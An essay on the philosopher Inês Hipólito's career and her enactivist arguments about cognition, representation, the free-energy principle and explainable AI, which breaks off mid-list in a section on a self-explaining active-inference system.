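# Inês Hipólito: her career, philosophy of mind and work on artificial intelligence

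## Who is Inês Hipólito, and how did she come to work on AI in Sydney?

Inês Hipólito is a Portuguese philosopher of mind and cognitive science who lectures on the philosophy of artificial intelligence at Macquarie University in Sydney. She studied in Lisbon and London, finished a doctorate at the University of Wollongong in 2020, taught in Berlin, and moved to Macquarie in 2023. Many of her early papers are about perception, language and mental illness. She came to AI later, through her argument that scientists have been too ready to picture the mind as a computer. She thinks this mistake now affects both how people build AI and what they believe it is.

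In *Why diversity and inclusion needs to be at the forefront* (Hipólito and Pirchner, 2023), an interview for the scientific publisher Frontiers, Pirchner asked about common misconceptions, and Hipólito named the idea that the mind works like a computer. She said that treating cognition as "a simple input-output process in the brain" leaves out the body and the society a person grows up in, and overlooks the biases that designers put into AI. *Is anything objective*, a conversation on the podcast Love and Philosophy, starts with a related complaint that thinking of the mind as a Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, has encouraged people to see language models as conscious and autonomous in a human way.

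### The dispute about minds

A mental representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. The belief that the kettle is on, for example, represents the kettle, and is false if the kettle is off. Many cognitive scientists apply the idea well below the level of belief, and hold that activity in the visual system represents edges and distances. If thinking consists of transforming such states according to rules, the mind is a sort of computer that takes in information through the senses, processes it in the brain and produces behaviour. This view is attractive largely because it explains how a purely physical thing could reason, since machines can follow rules.

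The main rival view that matters for Hipólito is enactivism, which holds that cognition is an organism's active engagement with its surroundings rather than information processing inside a head. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, the position dates from *The Embodied Mind*, a 1991 book by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. Enactivists begin with living things, which have to keep themselves going and so find some parts of the world worth approaching and others worth avoiding. An animal's past dealings with its environment shape what it does next, and what it does changes the environment in turn. The boundary between animal and environment can also move. Some spiders and insects breathe underwater by trapping air bubbles in the hair on their abdomens, and enactivists count the bubble, while it lasts, as part of the system that keeps the animal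 alive.

The original enactivists concluded from this that organisms do not build inner representations of a ready-made world at all, and that cognition does not depend on computation. They also distinguished organisms, which generate their own norms by staying alive, from machines that run on instructions from outside. A philosopher who accepts that distinction has reason to form views about AI.

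Radical enactivism, which the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin developed, rejects something more specific, the idea that the most basic forms of cognition have content. Content here means "correctness conditions such as accuracy and truth", according to an interview on the website of the University of Wollongong's *Enactive Cognition & Narrative Practices Research Group*, where Hutto works. Radical enactivists say that basic cognition involves sensitivity to information without any processing of it. A plant bending toward a window illustrates the idea. It responds to where the light is, but it contains no true or false representation of the light's position. Radical enactivists don't deny that a person doing arithmetic or telling a lie has thoughts with content.

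Predictive processing complicates the dispute. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. Higher levels of the system send predictions down, lower levels send back the errors, and the brain then revises its expectations or moves the body so that the input comes to match them. Most readers take this to be entirely a theory of representation, because predictions, like representations, can be wrong. But the theory also gives action a large role, which appeals to enactivists.

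The theory also has trouble with some familiar cases. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to a viewer who has just measured them. If the levels of the system exchange information as freely as the theory supposes, the viewer's knowledge should correct the appearance. In a 2022 paper listed among her publications on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Hipólito and her co-authors argued that explanations of the illusion based on prediction error fail. She has nonetheless continued to use the mathematics of prediction in her own work, some of it with the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

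### Lisbon, London and Wollongong

Most of the dates for Hipólito's degrees come from a secondhand profile on AcademicJobs, a recruitment site. The profile lists a first degree from Universidade Nova de Lisboa in 2010, an MPhil from Lusófona University in 2012, a master's in cognitive science from the University of Lisbon in 2016, another in neuroscience from King's College London in 2019, and the Wollongong doctorate in 2020. According to the same profile, her 2012 master's thesis won a merit award from the Portuguese ministry responsible for higher education.

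Other sources support only part of this list. Macquarie University's staff page gives her qualifications as BPhil, MPhil, MSc and DPhil, without dates or universities, so it supports little beyond the levels of study. It has one MSc where the fuller list has two, perhaps only because it names each kind of degree once. PhilPeople gives some separate support for the King's degree, listing her as a part-time master's student at the college's Institute of Psychiatry, Psychology and Neuroscience. That entry is undated, so the 2019 completion date comes from AcademicJobs alone, as do the dates of the three Lisbon degrees. The doctorate is better supported. Wollongong awarded it in 2020, through its School of Liberal Arts.

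Hipólito's studies in London and Wollongong seem to have overlapped. AcademicJobs dates a Wollongong postgraduate award to 2017, which suggests the doctorate began around then, two years before the master's at King's. Hipólito may have been studying part-time.

Hipólito has explained her move from philosophy into neuroscience in fairly general terms. She told Pirchner that curiosity about "our experience of the world" had always driven her, that teachers and mentors had encouraged it, and that she wanted to return to cognitive science as its founders intended it, a collaboration between disciplines. The Love and Philosophy conversation has a chapter on her move "From Portugal to Neuroscience" and others on Eastern philosophy and on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian philosopher who looked for the meaning of words in how people use them.

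Her publications from those years suggest that she went into neuroscience wanting to know what it could explain about experience, and already suspecting that it would miss something. A 2017 paper, *Mind-life continuity*, criticises both the computational model of life and its biological rival because their tools leave lived experience hidden behind yes-or-no answers in behavioural tests, or behind brain images. Another paper from the same year, in Portuguese, examines whether networks in the cortex can explain what Wittgenstein called language games, the everyday activities in which words get their meaning. In 2018 she co-edited a book on schizophrenia and the loss of common sense, with chapters from psychology, neuroscience and philosophy.

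Wollongong was a natural place to pursue that suspicion. Hutto had moved to Australia in 2013, according to the University of Wollongong's *Daniel Hutto*, and the university described its enactive cognition group as making eastern Australia "the place to be" for the approach. Hipólito's thesis took up the radical enactivists' challenge and argued that thinking is not always a kind of theorising. While writing it, she won the 2018 postgraduate paper prize of the Australasian Association of Philosophy, and from 2017 to 2020 she served on the association's committees for women in philosophy and for diversity. So she already had a place in Australian philosophy when she left for Germany.

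### Berlin and the turn to AI

Hipólito was a lecturer at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, where she worked in the Berlin School of Mind and Brain. AcademicJobs dates the job to 2021–2023. "Lecturer" is the safer title because it appears both on her own website and in IFILNOVA's *Inês Hipólito*, a biography from the philosophy institute at Nova in Lisbon that dates from her time in Berlin. People often describe the job as a postdoctoral fellowship, as one would expect straight after a doctorate. By IFILNOVA's count, she had 20 journal publications less than a year after her doctorate, a striking number even in a field where co-authorship is common.

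In 2021 the University of Amsterdam gave her its Amsterdam Brain and Cognition Talent Grant, which did more to set her present direction than her other appointment of that period. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' speaker biography, *Dr Inês Hipólito*, describes the project as one on the impact of AI on well-being. IFILNOVA describes it more philosophically, with AI as "an emergent property of individuals interacting in complex, smart societies". This second description, in which people produce AI together rather than being acted on by it from outside, is much closer to what Hipólito later argued at Macquarie.

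She called her subject at the time "augmented cognition". According to MIND Foundation's *Ines Hipolito*, she was asking how neurotechnology could serve as a treatment fitted to the individual patient, with examples including psychedelics and "ambient smart environments", meaning rooms and buildings with responsive technology built in. An enactivist expects a change in someone's surroundings to be a change in how that person thinks, and so has no special reason to treat a drug and a room as different kinds of intervention. Also in 2021, Hipólito, Robert William Clowes and Klaus Gärtner published *The Mind-Technology Problem*, an edited book on what smart devices do to minds and selves. By 2023 she had co-authored a paper that applied the earlier argument about brains, almost unchanged, to deep learning, the method behind current AI. The paper disputed the usual claim that artificial neural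 networks encode representations of things in the world.

In Berlin, Hipólito also became involved in Neurourbanism, a project on how dense cities affect health, particularly mental health, funded by the Berlin University Alliance. Hipólito and Pirchner describe her as co-leading it, the Royal College of Psychiatrists calls her a co-principal investigator, and AcademicJobs calls her the primary chief investigator. AcademicJobs dates the project from 2023 to 2025, so it ran mostly after she had left for Australia and should now be over.

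### Macquarie

Hipólito was at Macquarie by mid-2023. The Frontiers interview, which the website Robohub republished on 1 July that year, introduces her as a permanent lecturer there. On 15 August she gave a talk called "The Human Roots of AI" in the philosophy department's work-in-progress seminar. In the abstract, which Fabry (2023) circulated in *Macquarie Philosophy WiP Seminar on Tuesday 15 August 2023*, Hipólito says that AI grows out of human cultural practices and is not separate from them.

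The move from Berlin was a return to New South Wales. Wollongong is on the coast a little south of Sydney, and Macquarie is in the city's north. Macquarie also had philosophers with related interests, including John Sutton, who studies memory as extending beyond the brain, but her closest collaborators there have come from ethics and social philosophy. The *Our people* page of Macquarie University's Ethics and Agency research centre lists her as co-supervising a thesis on the ethics and politics of AI with Paul Formosa, the head of department. She has published with Formosa on whether AI systems can be agents, and with her colleague Paul-Mikhail Catapang Podosky on power in AI.

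Hipólito is currently a lecturer at Macquarie University, according to the university's staff page. The latest dated evidence is the programme for her keynote on 9 July 2026, in which the conference's host, the Australasian Association of Philosophy (AAP), described her as "a lecturer of Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence at Macquarie University". In the keynote, *Agentic Ai*, she set out to show that calling AI "agentic" shields the companies behind it from blame (Hipólito, 2026).

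Other biographies, including the one on Hipólito's own undated website, call her an assistant professor. This is probably a translation of "lecturer" rather than a different job. Australian universities use the British ranks, in which a lecturer is between an associate lecturer and a senior lecturer, and the nearest North American equivalent is an assistant professor. The Royal College of Psychiatrists also describes her as "tenure-track", which is harder to reconcile with the permanent post of 2023, since people on a tenure track don't yet have permanent posts. Her profile on Loop, the Frontiers research network, lists "Lecturer / Senior Lecturer" for both Macquarie and Humboldt, but this looks like a menu category and isn't evidence of a promotion.

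The notice for a talk at Deakin University in Melbourne, *The Eigenvector Trap* (Hipólito, 2025), also lists her earlier affiliations, Humboldt and King's College London, alongside Macquarie. The Humboldt link may reflect the Neurourbanism project, but it is unclear from the notice whether she still held a position at Humboldt or King's.

### Outside the university

Hipólito co-founded the International Society for the Philosophy of the Sciences of the Mind (in 2022, according to AcademicJobs). The Royal College of Psychiatrists calls her the society's president, but all other sources that give her a rank there, including the Deakin organisers in September 2025, call her vice-president, which is the better-supported title. She also hosted a podcast, *The PhilospHER's Way*, which Hipólito and Pirchner mentioned as ongoing in 2023.

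Her best-known commercial tie is to VERSES, a company that builds AI on active inference, an account of perception and action from Friston, its chief scientist. VERSES (2023) announced her as its AI Ethicist on 10 August 2023, but she must have started earlier, because the Frontiers interview lists her in that role at the beginning of July. Besides advising, she co-wrote a paper on making AI explain its own decisions with colleagues including Friston and the company's research director, Maxwell Ramstead, according to a VERSES notice about a 2023 workshop. The Royal College of Psychiatrists also lists her as a Senior Research Engineer there, while her own website has only "AI ethics advisor". These may be successive roles or loose descriptions of one.

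Her website also describes her as the founder and chief executive of MissionAI, which advises organisations on building an ethical culture around AI. London Speaker Bureau's *Dr. Ines Hipolito* repeats the claim, but it is an undated marketing page, and the claim may well have come from her.

It is unclear whether she still holds either position. The biographies that accompanied her talks in September 2025 and July 2026 mention neither VERSES nor MissionAI, but short biographies often leave things out. Macquarie University's *Gaining new insights into the complex relationship between cognition and AI* (2024) lists her as an ethicist at VERSES in an entry dated 10 June 2024. However, the web address of the interview it describes contains the date 10 June 2023, so the entry may not show that she held the role in 2024.

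## What did her doctoral work argue about thinking?

In her doctoral thesis, *Cognition as Interaction* (2020), Hipólito argues against one assumption, that all thinking is theorising of some kind. She calls it CET, short for "Cognition is Essentially Theoretical", and traces it to a standard picture in the philosophy of science, in which scientists predict and explain things by making inferences and by forming and testing hypotheses. People who accept CET extend this picture to everything a mind does. They think someone running to catch a ball does roughly what an astronomer does when working out where a comet will be next month, but very fast and without noticing.

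Hipólito denies that cognition is always theorising, though some of it is, as in astronomy. She suggests that cognition is at its core an interaction between an organism and its world. For example, someone running to catch a ball keeps moving so that it stays in a good place in her field of view, and needs no theory of where it will land.

### Why dropping content is not enough

Radical enactivists might seem to have already refuted CET, because if the most basic forms of cognition have no content, it is hard to see how they could amount to a theory.

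Hipólito answers that CET does not require content. It allows theorising to be reasoning with propositions, but also a kind of modelling that has no content of its own. In a scale model of a harbour, for example, the water rises and falls as it does in the real one, whether or not anyone takes the model to be about the harbour. A philosopher could hold that the brain models its surroundings in some such way, reject mental content entirely, and still believe that all cognition is theorising. A radical enactivist who likes predictive processing could easily come to hold this view.

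So Hipólito moves the argument from content to modelling, and asks why anyone should think that a nervous system models things. Scientists can model a nervous system, but they can also model many things that don't model anything themselves. She says we would need "special reasons" to treat the nervous system differently, and she doubts that there are any.

### Planets, calculators and brains

A planet shows how the argument works, although Hipólito's own comparisons, in a later paper, are with the weather and with societies. To predict the orbit of Mars, an astronomer can start with its position and velocity and apply Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the acceleration as

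a = −GMr/|r|³

where r is the position of Mars relative to the Sun, M is the Sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. A computer works out the acceleration, adjusts the velocity, moves the simulated planet a little way along and repeats. Mars does none of this. It has a velocity, but it doesn't keep a record of its velocity and consult it.

Some philosophers would dispute even the claim that Mars does not compute. Campbell and Yang (2021), in *Does the solar system compute the laws of motion?*, discuss an attractive account of computation that seems to imply that every deterministic physical system computes some function. If so, Mars computes, but so does every rock, and we learn nothing about minds from the claim that brains compute. Piccinini (2007), in *Computational Modelling vs. Computational Explanation*, concluded that only the strongest version of the view that everything computes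 matters to the philosophy of mind, and that only the most trivial versions are true.

The calculator is a harder case for Hipólito, because an engineer can model it computationally and it really does compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes that we ordinarily say calculators compute and rocks don't, but that it is hard to say what this distinction rests on. Being able to model something computationally therefore doesn't show whether it computes. To find out whether brains are more like planets or calculators, we have to look at what brains do. Hipólito's argument removes one reason for believing CET without giving a reason to think it false, which is enough for a thesis whose stated aim is "to raise doubts".

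### Seeing that a glass is graspable

Hipólito had already tried a more direct attack, for the case of perception, in *Perception Is Not Always and Everywhere Inferential* (2018). This short paper contributes to a debate about affordances between Shaun Gallagher, an enactivist philosopher, and Jakob Hohwy, a leading defender of predictive processing. Affordances are the opportunities for action that an environment offers a particular creature. For example, a glass affords grasping to a person with hands. Gallagher argued that affordances depend too much on the perceiver's situation to reduce to computations in the brain. Hohwy replied that they do reduce, because the brain learns over time to give more weight to sensory data from certain objects, and this weighting makes an object appear as something to use.

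Hipólito's main argument against Hohwy is that there is nothing for inference to do here. In a given situation a glass looks graspable, and doesn't also look ungraspable, so the perceiver has no rival hypotheses to choose between. I​n addition, she raises three problems for Hohwy's version of the theory, in which the brain is shut off from the world and has access only to sensory data:

- A brain that is never in contact with the things it represents could not perceive affordances directly.
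- Something in the brain would have to interpret its models, and since interpreting is itself a cognitive act, the explanation has only moved back a step.
- Hohwy himself had conceded that the Bayesian approach does not seem to bear directly on the full richness of experience.

The main argument is weak. Hohwy can say that the glass looks only one way because the inference has finished by the time the person sees anything. Some drawings, such as the wireframe cube that seems to flip back and forth, also look two ways in a single situation. The first problem arises only if people perceive affordances directly, which Hohwy denies. The second is more serious, but it applies only if a representation needs something to read it, and most defenders of representation say that other parts of the brain simply use it. Hohwy has the most trouble with the third, although a theory can be incomplete about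 experience and still be right about perception.

Hipólito also points out that many living things without nervous systems can sense, discriminate, learn and anticipate. This challenges the view that all of these abilities require inference in a brain. Although she later became less conciliatory towards predictive processing, in this paper she accepts it as an account of brain activity but denies that brain activity is all there is to cognition.

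### Culture without stored knowledge

If perception isn't theorising, it is less obvious how learning could affect what people see. *Culture in Mind* (Hutto, Gallagher and colleagues, 2020), a chapter Hipólito co-wrote as a doctoral student, addresses this problem. It begins with an experiment on colour. Greek, unlike English, has separate everyday words for light blue (*ghalazio*) and dark blue (*ble*). In 2009 Thierry and colleagues recorded electrical activity over the visual cortex while Greek and English speakers saw series of shapes with an occasional odd one out, such as a dark blue circle among light blue ones. About 200 milliseconds after an odd stimulus, before the viewer has paid attention to it, the brain produces a characteristic signal. For the blues, this signal showed a significant difference in the Greek speakers but not in the English speakers.

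Many philosophers would treat this as a possible case of cognitive penetration, in which a person's beliefs alter the content of what they see. Hutto and colleagues think this description is mistaken. Penetration requires both the belief and the perception to have content, and they hold that basic perception, like digestion, has none. In their view, culture instead "permeates" perception. Years of taking part in a community's practices change how a person's brain and body respond, without any message having to pass from their beliefs to their vision.

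Hutto and colleagues argue mainly against sympathetic opponents, including Maxwell Ramstead, who later worked with Hipólito. In 2016, Ramstead and colleagues argued that people become sensitive to cultural affordances through shared expectations. They said the brain holds these expectations in generative models, which are probabilistic descriptions of how hidden causes produce what it senses. They also wrote that we "must know what others expect us to expect". Hutto and colleagues call this "'musty' thinking" and deny that we must know this.

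Habituation, in which people stop reacting to a sound that keeps repeating, is a good test. They may react again if the sound becomes quieter, which simple fatigue doesn't explain, because a tired system should react even less to a quieter sound. The researcher Sokolov concluded that the nervous system must learn a "neuronal model" of the stimulus. Hutto and colleagues accept the observation, which shows that the organism has become able to respond selectively, but ask what the model adds. They think that talk of models gives "only the illusion" of an explanation until someone says what physical change counts as acquiring a model, and how that change amounts to knowledge that can drive behaviour.

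Hutto and colleagues draw on Wittgenstein's remarks on rules to argue that skilled behaviour comes from know-how instead of stored knowledge. Wittgenstein thought that in basic cases we follow a rule because we have been trained to go on in a certain way, without consulting any inner grasp of what the rule requires.

The argument is a fair challenge to people who use "model" and "knowledge" loosely. But Wittgenstein was asking what justifies a rule-follower, while Sokolov was asking what causes a reaction. Even if nothing justifies the listener's renewed response to the quieter sound, something in the nervous system must have changed since the sounds began, and the change must depend on how loud they were. Saying that the organism has become attuned names this change but doesn't explain it. The Greek experiment doesn't settle the matter either, since a defender of predictive processing would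 also expect a lifetime of speaking Greek to alter early vision.

### The brain as a dynamical system

By the time Hipólito published *Cognition Without Neural Representation* (2022), she rejected representation in the brain altogether. The paper contains the fullest version of her argument from models. She says a scientific model consists of data plus a theory about how something generated the data, whereas brain activity is what the scientist is trying to explain. So even if a model of the brain contains representations, it does not follow that the brain does. Researchers use the same kinds of mathematics to model the weather and societies, and if a model's features always carried over to its object, they should carry over in those cases too.

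She thinks philosophers have made this mistake repeatedly, each time with the newest technology. Jerry Fodor applied Turing's machines to the mind, networks of simple processors later inspired connectionism, and Bayesian statistics led to the idea of the predictive brain. Some of the people who built the tools were more careful. John von Neumann, who helped create the comparison between brains and computers, found it implausible, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, warned psychologists that "a few exciting words" would not solve all their problems.

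Hipólito argues that only people represent things, and only after a culture has taught them to use symbols and to reason. In her view, saying that neurons represent things credits part of a person with something only the whole person can do. She cites work on smell by Walter Freeman and Christine Skarda, who concluded that the experimenter decides what a pattern of neural activity stands for. An ARDC research profile lists a 2023 preprint in which she extends the point to computation, arguing that the fact that people compute doesn't mean their neurons do.

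In place of representation she proposes to describe neural activity as a dynamical system, one whose state changes over time according to how its parts influence one another. Her tool is dynamic causal modelling (DCM), a statistical method for brain scans. Simpler methods record which regions are active together. DCM estimates which region influences which, and how this changes. In the version she adopts, the brain moves among a small number of hidden states. Each state brings with it a pattern of connections between regions, with some random variation, and the connections produce the signals that the scanner picks up. The researcher writes this down as

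P(V, A) = P(V|A) P(A)

where V is the data and A the parameters, such as the strengths of the connections. P(A) is the probability of those parameters before the data come in, and P(V|A) is the probability of the data if the parameters are right. Adding up the right-hand side over every possible A gives P(V), which statisticians call the model evidence. (Hipólito gives this name to P(A), apparently by a slip.) The researcher builds several models and prefers the one with the most evidence.

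DCM is a respectable method, but it doesn't support her view over the opposing one. A neuroscientist who believes that the visual cortex represents edges can use it to study how the visual cortex affects neighbouring areas. Her own argument also applies to DCM, because its hidden states are features of a model and may not exist in the brain. She partly accepts this, calling both ways of interpreting brain data "purely theoretical", but replies that the brain undeniably changes over time in complex ways. However, laptops also change over time in complex ways, and they compute.

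### Error and absence

Neuroscientists can believe in representations without confusing a model with a brain, because animals often act on things they can't currently perceive. *Ecological Representations* explains that the point of a representation is to stand in for something distant in space or time, so that an animal can organise its behaviour around it.

Desert ants are a good example. An ant wanders in search of food and then runs more or less straight back to its nest. If an experimenter moves it somewhere else just before it sets off for home, it runs in the same direction for about the same distance and arrives where the nest would have been. The nest is out of sight, so the ant's present surroundings do not explain its route. Its mistake is the one we would expect if something inside it were keeping track of the way home. Nothing inside Mars keeps track of its path like this. The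 ant's behaviour looks like the special reason that Hipólito asked for in her thesis.

Philosophers have tried to say precisely what a representation does. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* describes it as a component that works somewhat like a map within a mechanism. On this account, the component counts as a representation because of what it does in the animal, not because scientists find that description convenient.

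Enactivists can reply with what Hutto and Myin call the hard problem of content. Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, explains it with tree rings. The number of rings in a trunk varies reliably with the tree's age, but the rings are not a true or false claim about its age. In the same way, some state of the ant may vary with the distance it has walked, and may steer its legs, without being accurate or inaccurate. The ant still goes wrong, but only in the sense that it needs to get home and fails.

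This reply shows that reliable variation is not enough for truth and falsity. But I don't think it removes the need for an inner stand-in, because without one nothing explains why the ant ends up in that particular wrong place.

Saying that only language-users think about absent things doesn't help either. According to a review of *Evolving Enactivism* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Hutto and Myin count all cognition as basic, and so without content, unless it involves public language or cultural symbols. The ant's journey home is therefore basic. Believers in representation also have unsolved problems, which *Ecological Representations* says include how representations get their meaning and how an animal could detect its own errors.

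Language raises a different difficulty for Hipólito, because she says that enculturated people do represent things. If reliable variation can't produce content in an ant, it is unclear how it produces content in a person. Gonçalves reports that Marcin Miłkowski and others complain that radical enactivists apply their hard problem to everyone else's theories but set it aside when they come to language. Hipólito answers that shared practices with symbols make the difference, which is plausible but explains little about how they do it.

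Gonçalves thinks that enactivists don't need to reject representation. He relies on the philosopher Frances Egan, who treats the content of neural states as a gloss that helps scientists understand their own theories, not as a property of the states themselves. Enactivists can accept this kind of content without having to explain where it comes from. But this is very close to Hipólito's position in a 2022 paper, which locates representation in the work of the scientist and quotes Egan with approval. On representation, then, Gonçalves settles the dispute largely by conceding her main point.

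His case for computation is a stronger challenge to her position. He holds that computing does not involve meaning, and that a system's causal structure limits what we can correctly describe it as computing. A brain could compute in this sense even if none of its states were about anything. Hipólito considers something similar in the 2022 paper, where she cites evidence that networks of non-neural cells can compute, but she objects that a notion broad enough to cover them would be "nothing like a computer". That is true, but it is a weak objection. *The Brain, In Theory*, a book excerpt in The Transmitter, points out that a brain is not a computer, because nobody can program it, and that whether it computes is a separate question. Hipólito could accept that it does and still reject CET, since a brain that computes in this thin sense need not be theorising about anything.

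## What did she do with Karl Friston and Maxwell Ramstead?

Karl Friston is a neuroscientist at University College London who developed dynamic causal modelling and the free-energy principle. Maxwell Ramstead is a philosopher who, while at McGill University in Montreal, helped Friston extend the principle from brains to living things in general, in *Answering Schrödinger's question* (Ramstead, Badcock and Friston, 2018). Hipólito wrote several papers with both of them between 2020 and 2023. The partnership was surprising because her thesis attacked the idea that all thinking is theorising, while Friston describes brains, and much else, in terms of inference and belief. In much of her work from these years, she argues that using these terms does not commit anyone to the view that brains theorise.

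### The free-energy principle

Friston's idea came out of data analysis. According to the University of Wollongong's *‘Life hates surprises’*, he drew conclusions from his data by minimising a quantity called free energy. He came to suspect that brains do the same with information from the senses, and later that every living thing does.

The calculation starts from a generative model, which uses probabilities to link hidden causes to observations. Suppose someone in bed feels a draught. The window is open on 20 per cent of nights, and there is a draught on 90 per cent of those nights and 10 per cent of the others. These numbers form a simple generative model, in which the probability of a draught is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

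The surprisal of an observation is −log p(observation), which is higher for rarer observations. Using natural logarithms, a draught has a surprisal of 1.35 and a night without one has 0.30. In realistic models surprisal is usually too hard to compute, because it means adding up over every possible combination of hidden causes. Free energy is a more manageable quantity that is never lower than the surprisal. Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, define it in a way that amounts to

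F = Σ q(s) log [q(s) / p(o, s)] ≥ −log p(o)

where o is the observation, s runs over the possible hidden causes, and q(s) is the current estimate of how probable each one is. If the person feels the draught but still gives the window only a 0.2 chance of being open, the free energy is 1.86. Raising the estimate to 0.69, the correct answer by Bayes's rule, lowers the free energy to 1.35, which is the surprisal itself. No further change of mind can lower it. Getting up and shutting the window can, because a night without a draught has a surprisal of only 0.30.

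According to active inference, perception and action both work this way. Perception revises the estimate, and action changes what there is to observe. Preferences enter the model as strong expectations, so an agent that "expects" to be warm acts to make itself warm.

The free-energy principle is the more general claim that any system that keeps itself in existence will look, to an outside observer, as if it minimises free energy. A fish, for instance, stays in water and so remains in the states that are usual for a fish. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, the principle also covers rocks, trees and societies, and experiments can no more refute it than they can refute calculus. They can only test the generative models that researchers build with it. Its defenders acknowledge this, and *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), which Friston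 co-wrote, describes the principle as "(almost) tautological".

### Markov blankets, from neurons to networks

To apply the principle, a researcher has to say which states belong to a system and which belong to its surroundings. The tool for this is the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. It is the set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside a system statistically independent of what is outside it:

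p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

Suppose a nerve signal depends on skin temperature, which depends on the weather. Of 100 occasions when the skin is cold, the weather is cold on 80, and something else, such as a cold shower, has cooled the skin on the other 20. The signal occurs on 72 of the 80 and 18 of the 20, which is 90 per cent in both cases. Someone who already knows the skin is cold therefore learns nothing more about the signal from the weather. If the same holds when the skin is warm, skin temperature is a Markov blanket between the weather and the signal.

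Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which affect the inside without being affected by it, and active states, which affect the outside without being affected by it.

Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues (2020), in *Markov blankets in the brain*, used blankets to ask what entitles neuroscientists to divide a brain into parts. (The other authors, in order, are Laura Convertino, Anjali Bhat, Friston and Thomas Parr.) They were arguing against the picture of the mind as a set of modules, which they thought recognised only one level of organisation. In their account the same pattern appears at several:

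- For a single neuron, the internal states are the conductances of its ion channels. The sensory states are the voltages of the neurons that feed into it, and the active state is its own voltage. The blanket therefore consists of voltages and is not the cell membrane.
- For two connected columns of cortex, certain pyramidal cells form the blanket, and other types of cell are internal to one column or the other.
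- For whole networks, the visual network can be internal and the sensorimotor network external, with the attention and default mode networks between them.

Hipólito and her co-authors say that swapping inside and outside in the last case would be equally valid, and that readers shouldn't take its anatomy too seriously. They also concede that they worked from known equations, which researchers mostly don't have for real brains. So they showed that standard models of neural tissue have this structure, which is a weaker result than finding it in the tissue itself, and Hipólito would insist on that difference.

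A separate paper with a similar title, *Parcels and particles* (Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues, 2020), does use data. Hipólito was fifth of its seven authors. They estimated how small parts of a brain influence one another in an example dataset and grouped those parts into blanketed parcels. They then discarded the internal states and any activity that died away quickly, and repeated the procedure on what remained. Each round produced larger and slower units. They had wanted a practical method for analysing brain scans, but found the theory "too involved" for that and presented the work as a case study.

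### Skilled movement without instructions

Hipólito, Manuel Baltieri, Karl Friston and Maxwell Ramstead wrote *Embodied skillful performance* (2021). They oppose optimal motor control theory, on which the brain issues detailed commands to the muscles. They also take choking, as when a tennis player starts thinking about her wrist and misses a serve she has hit thousands of times, as a sign that skill does not consist in applying explicit knowledge.

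On that theory, when someone reaches for a cup, a controller starts from the goal, a hand on the cup, and works backwards to the most efficient muscle contractions that would achieve it. It sends these to the arm as a command and a copy to a forward model, which predicts how the movement will feel. A state estimator compares this prediction with the actual sensations and updates its estimate of where the arm is, and the controller then chooses the next command.

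Hipólito and colleagues object that working backwards is extremely hard, because countless combinations of muscle activity would put the hand on the cup. They add that the standard way of separating the estimator from the controller assumes linear dynamics and well-behaved noise, which living bodies often lack. Actions in these models also tend to serve only the goal, rather than to find something out, as when someone feels along a wall for a light switch. Hipólito and colleagues allow that some extended versions may avoid this last problem.

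In active inference, the nervous system sends down a prediction of how the arm will feel when it reaches the cup. The prediction is wrong at first because the arm isn't there yet. Reflexes move the arm until the error disappears, so the nervous system doesn't have to compute a list of muscle contractions.

This is a real alternative, but it may not do away with instructions. A signal that specifies where the arm should go, and that the arm then follows, functions much like a command. Choking is also weak evidence against optimal control theory. The commands in that theory were never supposed to be conscious, so the theory is compatible with conscious attention disrupting them.

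The authors also have to explain why a theory that relies on predictions isn't a theory of inner modelling. They cite Friston's view that an agent is itself a model of its world, rather than something that has one, and argue that one generative model cannot be both the whole system and something the system uses. They conclude that generative models can be "purely formal" tools for scientists. The argument works for any single model, but it doesn't rule out that a system which is itself a model also contains other models.

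### Do neural representations explain anything?

In *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?*, Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) had already asked whether neural representations help explain anything under the principle. They started from two sceptical positions. Frances Egan's view is that the mathematics provides the explanation and content is a gloss. Fictionalism treats representations as useful fictions, like the ideal gas in physics. From there, they argued for what they call "a nuanced form of realism".

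They argue that a system with a Markov blanket, if it also keeps to its characteristic states, can be correctly described in two ways. One describes how its internal states change physically. The other treats the average internal state as fixing a probability distribution over what is outside. For the person in bed, some level of neural activity might correspond to a 0.69 probability that the window is open. As the activity rises, we can say that neurons are changing or that a belief is changing, and the mathematics links the two descriptions. They think this gives internal states meaning without an experimenter having to add it.

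This is meaning only in a limited sense. The "beliefs" are probability distributions, so they are neither true nor false, and they belong to the whole body, not just the brain. The external causes in the model need not exist.

Hipólito, Friston and Ramstead leave one major problem open, which is how such a state could misrepresent anything. They suggest that free energy could help, because it measures how badly the sensory data fit the organism's hypothesis. But a hypothesis can have low free energy and still be false. For example, a walker who mistakes a rope for a snake at dusk may have a hypothesis that fits the data very well.

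Hipólito's 2022 case against neural representation is hard to reconcile with this paper, while her co-authors moved towards accepting such representation. In *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020), Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues, including Friston, simulated groups of neuron-like agents that came to encode recoverable information about a stimulus, and treated this as a basic form of representation. Hipólito was not an author, but they thank her for her comments.

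### An AI that explains itself

In the last of these papers, *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) proposed an AI system that could report why it made a decision. The other authors, in order, are Safae Essafi Tremblay, Jason Fox, Gabriel René, Friston and Ramstead. All seven list an affiliation with VERSES, where Hipólito was the AI ethicist.

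They begin from the complaint that deep learning systems are black boxes, which usually cannot say how confident they are. A system built on active inference would have an explicit generative model with labelled parts, so an auditor who understood such models could read off what contributed to a decision. The authors then add a form of introspection, with three levels:

1. The lowest level estimates the state of the world and selects actions.
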